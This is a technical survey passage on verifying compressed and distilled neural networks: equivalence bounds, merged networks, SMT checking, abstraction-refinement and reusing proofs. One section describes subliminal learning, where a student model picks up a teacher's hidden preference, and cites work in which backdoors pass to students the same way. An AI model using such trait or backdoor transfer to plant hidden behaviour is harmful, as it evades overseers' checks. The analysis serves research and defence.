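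Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies the input by fixed weights. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the bounds on these products. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and also at most k. An earlier method always uses the bound q. At q = 1 and k = 0 this gives 1, although the product is 0. The smaller of q and k is a better bound, but it isn't linear. It can be written as

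q − ReLU(q − k),

so the verifier can handle it with existing techniques for bounding ReLU.

Liu and colleagues tested this approach on 1,400 problems about ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a small network distilled from the language model BERT. They obtained tighter bounds than the earlier method did on most problems, but they describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

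Text also makes it harder to choose a region. A language model represents each word as a vector, and Liu and colleagues let the vectors of chosen words move by a small distance. They point out that a proof for this region covers any synonym whose vector lies inside it. This can save a lot of testing, since ten words with five synonyms each give about 60 million versions of a sentence. But most vectors in the region don't correspond to any word, and a small region may contain no synonyms.

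For the sentence classifiers in the competition, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that receives this list. The designers rephrased each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. A new paraphrase can fall outside the box, so these proofs also depend on the sample of paraphrases.

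These networks are all far smaller than deployed language models. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers and more than 50 times as many as VGG-16. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the main formal techniques apply only to small networks so far, though it predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible. Proving that such a model agrees with its compressed version would require bounding both networks at once.

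### Whether worst-case proof is too strict

Li and colleagues argue that worst-case verification can be "overly stringent" in practice, because engineers may have to discard an efficient network over a negligible risk. Designers normally promise that a system will work with high probability, so it seems odd to hold its compressed version to a higher standard. The results on particle jets strengthen this argument, because a test that rejects nearly every compressed network on any sizeable region is of little help in choosing between them.

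The opposing view is that certification exists to deal with rare inputs. Kaulen and colleagues write that formal guarantees are essential for certifying safety-critical systems. One of their benchmarks comes from the aerospace company Collins, which wants to show regulators that a network has no unintended functions. A collision-avoidance system mostly operates in situations where any advice would do. Its value lies in a few dangerous encounters, and a high average score can conceal failure in them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) similarly argues that language models need formal guarantees because they can score well on benchmarks by relying on superficial cues.

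Even a small share of exceptions can matter. Li and colleagues suggest γ = 0.9999 as an example for aviation. If the guarantee also covered 99.99% of the inputs received in use, a network that gives advice once a second would receive an input outside the guarantee about every three hours on average. Not every such case would be dangerous, but the guarantee doesn't limit how large the difference can be on these inputs.

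Worst-case proof is hardest to justify when it requires exact agreement between f and g, because a changed answer near a class boundary may be harmless. The remedy is to choose a better relation between f and g while still covering every input. For an aircraft, one could require that g never recommends a turn that f scores as much worse than f's own choice. This allows harmless changes and still rules out dangerous ones throughout the region. When individual errors do little harm and nobody is looking for inputs that cause them, as in sorting holiday photographs, a measured error rate is enough, and tests can provide it without a proof.

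A system can also keep a compressed network that fails on part of the region. A verifier that splits the region can record which pieces it has proved, and the system can use g on those pieces and f on the rest. In the running example, it would use g up to 0.9 and f above that, and it would never miss an alarm. This requires a list of the unproved pieces, because their total volume is not enough to determine when to switch.

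## What can be certified about a distilled network

Most of the equivalence proofs described so far compare f with a pruned or rounded copy of itself. A distilled student g usually shares no weights with its teacher f, so a proof can rely on much less common structure.

### What the loss minimises

For an input x, a classifier f produces a score fᵢ(x) for each class i. Distillation turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function that has an extra parameter, the temperature T:

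pᵢ = e^(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x)/T).

The same formula applied to g gives the student's probabilities qᵢ. In the notation of Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, lightly changed, the loss on one input is

−T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ,

and training minimises its average over the training inputs. Engineers often add a second term for the correct labels.

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 4. The student then learns more about how the teacher scores the wrong classes. The factor T² stops the gradient from shrinking as T rises.

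On any one input, the loss is smallest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. The scores of g then equal those of f except for a constant added to all of them, so both networks choose the same class by the same lead. But this holds only for training inputs, and only if training reaches the minimum. The average loss can be small even when the error is large on a few inputs.

The running example has a single numerical output, so the natural loss is the squared difference. The student g(x) = ReLU(x) has zero loss on S and never sounds the alarm. With training inputs spread evenly over all of D, its average squared error is 0.033. If the third neuron of f contributed 10,000·ReLU(x − 0.9999) instead, the average would be 0.00003, but the largest difference between f and g would still be 1.

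### Neurons without counterparts

Bisimulation merges neurons within f, and differential verification pairs each neuron of f with one of g. A student trained from random weights has no such pairing with its teacher, even if the two have the same shape and compute the same function.

The teacher f(x) = ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) and a student g with the same two neurons in the opposite order have equal outputs for every x. If a verifier pairs the neurons by position and applies ReluDiff's rules with plain intervals, it can only prove that f − g lies between −9.9 and 9.9. Subtracting the networks' separate ranges gives −2 to 2, so tracking the difference produces a looser bound here.

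Reordering the neurons solves this toy problem, but a trained student's neurons may not match the teacher's well in any order. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) compared teachers and students neuron by neuron and got inconclusive results. They then compared how similar each network's internal features are for pairs of inputs, which doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. By this measure, distilled image classifiers resembled their teachers more than students trained on labels did, but distilled language models often resembled theirs less. The measure summarises sampled inputs, so it can't bound the difference between teacher and student over a region of inputs.

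Students that start as pruned copies of their teachers are an exception, because a verifier can still pair their neurons.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues measured how often students agree with their teachers. They distilled a small digit classifier into a network of the same shape. With enough training images, student and teacher chose the same class on over 99% of test images.

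A larger network, ResNet-56, behaved differently on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The student again had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. Yet the student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set. They agreed on about 95% of the training images.

To find the cause, they distilled a smaller network, ResNet-20, into another of the same shape. The student and teacher agreed on 79% of training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. The student ended up far from the teacher when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. Training can therefore fail to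 find a solution that the student is able to represent.

High agreement can also have little to do with distillation, because two accurate classifiers agree whenever both are right. Stanton and colleagues controlled for this by distilling other students from an independent teacher. Those students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did.

The students in these experiments could still be good classifiers. When teacher and student had the same shape, the student could even be more accurate than its teacher, which requires the two to disagree on some inputs. But the result is discouraging for certification. If a fifth of the test images are counterexamples to Top-1 equivalence, a verifier cannot prove equivalence on any region that contains even one of them.

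Later studies also found that the match is imperfect, but they differ on how much this matters. Lanzillotta and colleagues never observed 100% agreement, but found that the benefit of distillation rises with agreement, especially when the student has little data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61%. But in language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher.

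A distilled coding agent can succeed without closely imitating its teacher. According to *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a student trained on the recorded work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared only 20.4% of its teacher's tool signatures when it solved a task, and 19.3% when it failed. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure may help the student succeed, but a gap of about one percentage point only weakly supports this.

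A student network that imitates its teacher imperfectly can still copy the teacher's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared distilled students that classify particle jets with identical networks trained without a teacher. In all 30 teacher–student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the network trained alone. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score should not be the default evidence that distillation has worked. The jet-tagging results support that view, since the score doesn't show which behaviour the student has lost or which mistakes it has copied.

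### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

A student can also acquire behaviour that seems to be absent from its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who published their results in *Nature* in 2026, call this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
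2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat". A test of how well it continues number lists would not reveal this.

The explanation given by Cloud and colleagues relies on teacher and student starting from the same weights. In outline, suppose that the teacher's weights are the student's starting weights plus a small change Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how each output on the training data responds to each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, and a training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. This direction never points away from Δ, because

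Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

Training on unrelated data can therefore pull the student towards everything that Δ changed, including the preference for cats. The argument covers a single small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports a small experiment on handwritten digits in which a student trained for many steps acquired its teacher's trait by matching auxiliary outputs alone.

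This need not conflict with Stanton and colleagues' finding that giving a student its teacher's initial weights did not improve agreement, because their networks trained for a long time from a random start. In most subliminal experiments, both models are light modifications of one fully trained model, so the student starts close to the teacher's final weights. That is more like the 37.5% mixture, which did improve agreement.

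Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues studied models trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The effect was strongest when the correction had a medium rank (a measure of its complexity) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one case, a test without the system prompt used in training would have missed most of the effect. The student named "wolf" in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

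In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Nief and colleagues' title therefore seems too strong, although they tested much larger models. Tang and colleagues also varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had learned from a teacher without the preference.

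| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| the entire starting model | 97% | 35.3 |
| initial weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Chance alone would rarely put more than about 2% of the students in the last row above every control. The effect therefore doesn't require shared initial weights, but it is usually small without them. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models. The strongest cross-model results for Pythia often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in ordinary distillation.

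Animal preferences are harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which capabilities and backdoors (behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off) passed to students in the same way. A proof of equivalence would not help here, because if f has a backdoor and g is equivalent to f on a region containing the trigger, then g has the backdoor too.

Distillation can also leave unwanted abilities behind. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were nearly identical on both languages. A student with random initial weights learned to imitate the oracle equally well.

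When the researchers then trained all three models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the random student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The two students had behaved alike on the test data, but only one still had an advantage in learning Korean. Even a proof of ε-equivalence between them would not have revealed this difference, because it covers the outputs of the current weights, not the results of further training.

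Lee and colleagues use this to make unlearning harder to reverse. They suppress an ability in a model, then distil that model into a new network. Starting the new network from random weights takes a lot of computation, so they also tried starting it from a copy of the first model with its weights shrunk and mixed with noise. With enough noise, the resulting network was as robust as one retrained without the unwanted data and took 60–80% of the computation. In a more realistic test on Gemma-2-2B, a weaker version of the method reduced the score on exam questions by an average of 4.88%.

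### Bounding the difference after training

General verifiers that run on a joined network need no paired neurons, so they can compare f with any student. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, build the joined network, which they call a merged network, in four steps:

1. The first layer stacks the two weight matrices, so that both halves receive the same x.
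2. Later layers keep the halves separate by setting every weight between them to zero.
3. If the student has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values on unchanged until the teacher catches up.
4. A final layer subtracts the student's outputs from the teacher's.

Reachability analysis then computes a set that contains every output the merged network can produce on D. The bound ε is the distance from zero to the furthest point in this set. ε is exact if the set is exact, and is still a valid upper bound if the set is too large.

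Xiang and Shao call two networks "approximately bisimilar with precision ε" if their outputs are never more than ε apart on the input set. This is ε-equivalence, except for the choice of distance between lists of outputs. Unlike Prabhakar's δ-bisimulation, it doesn't require any neurons to behave alike.

Their definition of the smallest such ε mistakenly takes the supremum (least upper bound) of all valid values, which is infinite because any number above a valid ε is also valid. It should take the infimum (greatest lower bound). Their calculations use a later equation that correctly defines this ε as the largest value of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ over the input set.

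They tested the method on 27 ACAS Xu networks, replacing each network, which has 300 hidden neurons, with a student that has 20. The computed ε ranged from 0.0013 to 0.1838 and was below 0.05 for 22 of the 27. The experiment concerned one safety property, which applies when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, so the bounds presumably cover only those encounters.

Xiang and Shao then used the students to check the teachers. They enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by ε and tried to prove that the student's outputs never fall in the enlarged set. If they never do, the teacher's outputs can't fall in the original unsafe set. This proved the teacher safe in 18 of the 27 cases. In the nine uncertain cases, six teachers were safe and three were unsafe. Xiang and Shao attribute the uncertain results mainly to values of ε that were too large. That can explain only the six safe cases,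 since no valid ε could prove an unsafe teacher safe.

The students took 13 seconds in total to check, against 2,238 seconds for the teachers. But the nine uncertain cases still required a check of the teacher, and they included most of the slow ones. Those checks took 1,792 seconds, so the overall saving was about 19%. This figure leaves out the time needed to compute ε, which the paper does not report. Computing ε requires analysing a merged network that contains the whole teacher, so it could take longer than the time saved by checking the students.

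An SMT solver offers another way to compare networks of different shapes. Such a solver determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions has a solution. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, write each neuron with weighted sum z and output h as

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

They do this for both networks, give them the same input variables, and add the condition that the outputs differ by at least ε. If the solver finds a solution, the values of the input variables are a counterexample. If it proves that no solution exists, the outputs differ by less than ε on the whole region. In the running example with g(x) = ReLU(x) and ε = 0.05, any x from 0.905 to 1 is a solution.

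The approach is sound and complete in principle. It can also check whether two networks choose the same top class, or rank the first k classes in the same order. But Eleftheriadis and colleagues say it does not scale to the usual MNIST networks, which are tiny by current standards.

They also point out that approximate equivalence need not be transitive. This matters when engineers distil in stages. If f and g differ by at most 0.05, and g and a still smaller network h differ by at most 0.05, then f and h may differ by as much as 0.1. Agreement on the top class is transitive, so if it holds at each stage on the same region, it also holds between the first network and the last.

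### Whether more distillation lowers the bound

If ε is too large, an engineer can train the student further. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2024) propose a loop for this in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*. They compute ε with the merged network, collect inputs on which the error exceeds a threshold, add corrected versions to the training data, distil again and recompute ε.

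In the paper's experiment, the teacher had random weights and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the student had two layers of five. Both inputs ranged from 0 to 0.5. The loop reduced ε by 36%, from 0.107 to 0.069, and both values are guaranteed for every input in that range. However, the experiment covers only one pair of very small networks with two inputs, and the paper does not compare the loop with ordinary further training.

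The paper also argues that distillation minimises ε in general. At high temperatures, e^(y/T) is close to 1 + y/T. If the scores of each network average zero on every input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score gᵢ is then approximately

(gᵢ − fᵢ) / (mT²),

where m is the number of classes and the loss omits the factor T². (The paper prints this with the opposite sign.) This is proportional to the gradient of (gᵢ − fᵢ)², so high-temperature distillation does approximately minimise squared error. From there, Chen and colleagues conclude that it minimises ε, which they describe as roughly the largest |fᵢ − gᵢ|.

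That last step does not follow, because the loss is an average over training inputs, while ε is a maximum over the region. The running example provides a counterexample, with students of the form g(x) = a·ReLU(x) and training inputs spread evenly over D.

| Student | Average squared error | Largest error on D |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.145, smallest average squared error | 0.026 | 0.855 |
| a = 1.526, smallest largest error | 0.075 | 0.474 |

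Training the second student to minimise squared error will move it towards the first. This cuts the loss by 65% but raises the largest error by 80%. The second student sounds the alarm from about x = 0.983, while the first never does.

If the average squared error over n training inputs is s, the squared error on any one of them is at most ns. With 10,000 inputs and an average squared error of 0.0001, the largest error on the training data is at most 1. Extending even this loose bound to the rest of D requires a limit on how fast f − g can change between training inputs.

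The correction step also has a flaw. As printed, it adds a positive fraction of the largest error to the student's output, even when that output is already too high. If the teacher gives 1.0 and the student 1.1, the new target is above 1.1. Using the teacher's output as the target would avoid this.

The loop can still be useful because it adds training data where the student is worst, which gives those inputs more weight in the average. But the guarantee comes from recomputing ε at the end, and the same check could be used after any other training method.

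### Certifying the student without the teacher

An engineer who needs a safe controller may not care whether the student network matches its teacher. The engineer can instead specify what the student must do and prove that it meets the specification. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) uses distillation for this purpose, turning a network into one that a verifier can handle before deployment.

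Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, go further by making the student a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of simple comparisons. Their method, VIPER, repeats three steps and keeps the best tree:

1. Let the current student control the system and record the states it reaches. (The teacher does this in the first round.)
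2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the training data.
3. Train a new tree, sampling states more often when a wrong action there would be costly.

A mistake in state s is weighted by V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total future reward if the teacher stays in control and Q(s, a) is the reward if it takes action a first. Bastani and colleagues show why these weights matter with an example in which ranking two students by disagreement rate puts them in the wrong order. One student disagrees with its teacher on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, yet earns nothing. The other disagrees on a large share of steps and earns almost as much as the teacher.

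One of Bastani and colleagues' trees plays a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. To prove that the tree never loses, they show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Applying this result repeatedly covers a game of any length. An SMT solver can check the 40-step result because the ball's motion and the tree's decisions are both piecewise linear.

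The first attempt at a proof failed because the solver found a starting position from which the tree loses. The researchers then lengthened the paddle slightly, so the proof is for a slightly easier game. It also assumes that the ball's motion is known exactly and that the ball has a minimum vertical speed. For another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, their proof holds only for the first ten time steps and for a linear approximation of the physics.

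VIPER's trees have fewer than 1,000 nodes and, on these tasks, earn the same reward as the teacher network. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER does not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. VIPER also needs a short description of the system's state, such as the positions of the ball and paddle, rather than the pixels on the screen.

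The proof about Pong does not depend on the teacher, so it would hold even if the teacher sometimes lost, but it covers only what the specification requires. In the running example, the specification could require the alarm to sound at every reading of 0.96 or more. The student g(x) = ReLU(x) fails at x = 1, and a verifier can establish this without f. But an alarm that always sounds would pass, so the specification also needs a rule that the alarm stays silent below 0.95. When nobody can write down all the rules that matter, f is still useful as a reference, even though it makes mistakes.

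## Carrying a proof from one network to the other

A safety proof can take a verifier hours, and it holds only for the exact weights analysed. Compression changes those weights, so an engineer who has proved something about f would like to extend the result to g instead of starting again. The opposite direction can also save work when g is easy to analyse, because a proof about g may settle a question about f.

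### The slack rule

Suppose a verifier has proved that f(x) ≤ c − s for every x in D, so that f stays below the limit c with slack s. If f and g are ε-equivalent on D, then

g(x) ≤ f(x) + ε ≤ c − s + ε,

which is at most c whenever s is at least ε. The argument works equally well from g to f, and for lower limits.

In the running example, suppose the alarm must sound at every reading of 0.96 or more and stay silent below 0.95. The output of f is 1.56 at 0.96, which leaves a slack of 0.06 above the alarm level of 1.5. Below 0.95 the output stays under 1.45, which leaves a slack of 0.05. If compression rounds the weight of 10 to 9.6, the outputs of f and g differ by 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.9), which is at most 0.04 on D. This is less than either slack, so g satisfies both rules and doesn't need to be verified separately.

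Each transfer uses up slack. At 0.96, g outputs 1.536, which is only 0.036 above the alarm level. The rule can't carry a proof about g over to f here because 0.036 is less than 0.04, even though f does sound the alarm.

A test score cannot determine ε. The pruned network g(x) = x matches f exactly on S, so the observed difference is zero, but if we used zero as ε, we would certify an alarm that never sounds.

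Even a proved ε may not save work, since computing it can be harder than verifying g alone. The rule saves work when one ε serves many properties on the same D, or when the two networks' weights are so close that differential verification is quick. Xiang and Shao used the rule in the other direction, to certify ACAS Xu teachers from their students.

### Removing neurons that never switch

If ε is zero, every property of the outputs on D carries over in both directions without slack. Exact bisimulation achieves this for all inputs but can rarely merge any neurons. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021) remove more neurons by requiring equality only on D. They call a neuron stable if it is always off or always on for inputs in D.

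Deleting a neuron that is always off does not change the network's output. A neuron that is always on passes on its weighted sum, so it is a linear function of the previous layer. If a layer has several such neurons, some may be linear combinations of the others, and these can be deleted after their outgoing weights are moved to the neurons that remain. If every neuron in a layer is always on or always off, the layer can be merged into the next.

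The third neuron of the running example computes ReLU(x − 0.9). On [0, 0.9] its weighted sum is never positive, so removing the neuron is exact. On [0, 1] the sum reaches 0.1, so the neuron has to stay. A proof of exactness on [0, 0.9] therefore does not apply if the sensor can read 0.96.

To check stability, Serra and colleagues describe each neuron by linear conditions and a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

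w·x + b = h − r,  0 ≤ h ≤ Mz,  0 ≤ r ≤ M(1 − z).

Here h is the neuron's output, r is the size of the negative part that the ReLU discards, and M is a number larger than either can be. Setting z = 1 forces r to zero and turns the neuron on, while z = 0 turns it off. Solvers for mixed-integer linear programming handle problems of this kind. Earlier methods used them to find the highest and lowest weighted sum of each neuron separately, which means two hard problems per neuron. Serra and colleagues search for all stable neurons together:

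1. Run f on the training data and discard every neuron that is on for some inputs and off for others.
2. Ask the solver for an input in D that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state not yet seen.
3. Discard those neurons and repeat until the solver proves that no such input exists. The neurons that are left are stable.

On CIFAR-10 classifiers, this was 183 times faster than the earlier method at the median. In the running example with S as the data, the third neuron passes step 1, but when the solver checks [0, 1], it finds a reading above 0.9 and discards the neuron.

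The MNIST experiments used an unusually large input domain, in which each of the 784 pixels could take any value between 0 and 1. The guarantee therefore covers every possible image, not just small boxes around a few images. The networks were small, with two layers of 100 to 800 neurons or up to five layers of 100.

Serra and colleagues could remove almost nothing from networks trained in the ordinary way. Their reductions came from networks trained with ℓ₁ regularization, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and makes more neurons stable. With a penalty that did not reduce accuracy, they removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large MNIST classifiers. On CIFAR-10 they removed up to 56% of the connections. The compressed network is exactly equivalent to the regularized network, but not to the one the engineer would have trained without the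 penalty.

They also tried judging stability from the training data alone, without a proof. This marked 32% of the neurons in MNIST classifiers as stable and about 41% in CIFAR-10 classifiers. Only around 1% of these neurons changed state on the test images. This doesn't prove the shortcut is safe, because test images can miss the same rare inputs that the training data missed.

A small weight is not a reliable sign that a connection can be removed harmlessly either. When Serra and colleagues removed the same number of connections by pruning the smallest weights, they kept 18% of the connections that the exact method had removed.

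### A network that is never below f

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) constructs g so that g(x) ≥ f(x) for every x. To prove that f never exceeds c on D, it is then enough to prove that g never does. The proof needs no bound ε on the difference between the two networks' outputs, which may be large. Nobody would deploy such a g, because its outputs are too high, but it may be easier to verify than f.

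The method first sorts hidden neurons by whether raising a neuron's output raises or lowers the network's output. It splits any neuron that does both into copies that divide its outgoing weights between them. It also separates positive from negative outgoing weights, so one neuron can become four. The method can then merge neurons of the same kind in the same layer. If they raise the network's output, the merged neuron takes the largest of their incoming weights from each neuron in the previous layer and the sum of their outgoing weights. If they lower it, the merged neuron takes the smallest incoming weights instead. Neither kind of merge can lower the network's output.

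All three hidden neurons in the running example raise the output. A bias can be treated as a weight on a constant input of 1, so the merged neuron has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of 0 and an outgoing weight of 11. This gives g(x) = 11·ReLU(x), the same network that δ-bisimulation produced at δ = 0.9. This one-neuron network was useless as a replacement for f, but as an abstraction it proves that f never exceeds 11 on D.

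Suppose the limit is 3 instead. The original network satisfies it, since f never exceeds 2, but the verifier reports x = 1 as a counterexample because g(1) = 11. Running f on the same input gives 2, so the counterexample is spurious and shows only that g is too high.

Refinement undoes part of a merger. For each original neuron, Elboher and colleagues multiply the change merging made to an incoming weight by the change it made to the neuron's output on the counterexample, then split off the neuron with the largest product. At x = 1, merging raised the third neuron's bias by 0.9 and its output from 0.1 to 1, so its product is 0.81. The products for the other two are zero. Splitting off the third neuron leaves the first two merged and makes g equal to f. The verifier can now prove the limit.

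One split is often not enough. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network outputs −6 on one input and the abstract network outputs 6. After one split, the abstract network outputs 1, so if the limit is zero, the input is still a spurious counterexample. The process always ends, because enough splits restore f. But *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the approach helps only if it reaches a conclusion before f is fully restored.

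The construction's main lemma omits a condition. Taking the largest incoming weight raises a neuron's output only if its inputs are not negative. Later layers receive ReLU outputs, which satisfy this, but the first hidden layer may receive negative numbers. For example, merging ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−2x) gives 2·ReLU(−x). At x = −1 the original neurons add up to 3 and the merged one gives 2, so g is below f. Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, need the same condition for their own method and meet it by adding a layer that replaces each input x with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).

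Manino and colleagues also find that global abstractions, which are valid for all inputs, tend to be very loose. Their own global abstraction returns a range that contains the network's output f(x) for every input x and shrinks to the exact value at one chosen input. Around that input, the range was several orders of magnitude tighter than those from earlier global methods.

### Whether abstraction saves time

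Elboher and colleagues combined their method with the verifier Marabou and tested the combination on 90 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 20 hours each. The combination solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. On the problems that both solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds with Marabou alone to 1,045 with the combination. Both also solved 805 of 900 robustness problems, and the median time on those fell from 15 seconds to 0.026. But Marabou alone solved 893 of the 900, including 88 that the combination did not.

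Fewer neurons do not fully explain these gains. On the first set of problems, the final abstract networks averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals, because splitting neurons into copies had first enlarged the networks. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the abstract networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) choose more carefully which neurons to merge in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*. Their tool, ARVerifier, splits each neuron into at most two copies. It gives priority to merging neurons with similar incoming weights, overlapping ranges on D and similar outputs on inputs that an attack has found near the decision boundary. It stops merging when the abstract network violates the property on one of those inputs.

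They ran ARVerifier and two earlier abstraction methods on 336 ACAS Xu and MNIST problems, using Verinet as the verifier for all three methods. The first row of the table comes from a separate comparison in the same paper.

| Method | Problems solved | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Verinet alone | 302 | 63,279 |
| with the method of Elboher and colleagues | 301 | 96,826 |
| with NARv | 306 | 65,152 |
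| with ARVerifier | 315 | 51,445 |

Both earlier methods made Verinet slower overall, and the one by Elboher and colleagues also solved one problem fewer. Their large gains with Marabou therefore seem to depend on how slow Marabou was. ARVerifier reduced the total time by 19% with Verinet and by 12% with either α,β-CROWN or Marabou. (Liu, Dong and colleagues give its improvement over NARv as 26.64%, but the reduction in time is 21%. They divided by the shorter time in this case and by the longer one elsewhere.)

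The benefit is limited to harder problems. On the smallest MNIST network and the smaller perturbation, α,β-CROWN took 0.39 seconds per problem alone and 2.18 with ARVerifier. Building an abstraction takes more time than it saves if a verifier can already handle f in under a second.

### Proofs that another program can check

A proof carried over from g to f relies on the code of the program that built the abstraction as well as that of the verifier. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes that the tools write out their reasoning for an independent program to check. The written proof has two parts:

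1. The abstract network g satisfies the property.
2. If g satisfies the property, so does f.

A version of Marabou can already produce the first part. For the second, the proposal covers the reductions of Ladner and Althoff, which delete neurons and add their ranges to the next layer's biases. The checker confirms, layer by layer, that each deletion added the right interval. It doesn't have to choose which neurons to delete, so it can be a simple program and can use exact arithmetic.

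The paper's worked example contains a mistake that a checker should catch. It deletes three neurons with ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5, and correctly adds the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the output's bias. But the version it passes to Marabou uses [−0.05, 0.45] for that bias, which is the range calculated for the output. That output range is also wrong and should be [−0.25, 0.65]. The property in the example is that the output never becomes negative, so replacing a contribution of about −0.5 with one of at least −0.05 could make an unsafe network appear safe.

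The proposal had not been implemented when the paper appeared in 2025, so the size of such proofs and the time needed to check them were still unknown.

### Reusing a proof after the weights change

Developers often produce many compressed versions of one network and want to certify all of them. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) describes how to reuse parts of the proof for f when verifying its quantized and pruned versions.

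Their method relies on templates. A template is a box of values for the neurons in one layer, together with a proof that the rest of the network behaves correctly whenever that layer's values lie in the box. For a new input region, the verifier computes ranges only as far as this layer. If the ranges lie inside the box, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

In the running example, a template could allow the first two neurons to output up to 1 and the third up to 0.04. The output of f is then at most 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the alarm stays silent. The input region from 0.92 to 0.94 falls inside this template. If compression changes the weight of 10 to 9.6, the old proof of the template no longer applies, because the output layer has changed. But the new proof for g is one line (1 + 9.6 × 0.04 = 1.384), and the template can then be reused for any number of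 input regions that fall inside it. This kind of reuse needs neither ε nor slack, because the proof about f is only used to make a good guess about which template to try.

Ugare and colleagues report speedups of up to 4.1 times over the verifier DeepZ. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, explain when such gains are possible. If every layer takes equally long to analyse, templates after layer k of L that cover a share ρ of the input regions save

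ρ(L − k)/L

of the work, minus the time spent creating and checking templates. With seven layers, templates after the third layer and 80% of the regions covered, the saving is at most 46%, which is a speedup of 1.8 times. A speedup of 4.1 times means saving 76%, so nearly all regions must match templates placed very early in the network.

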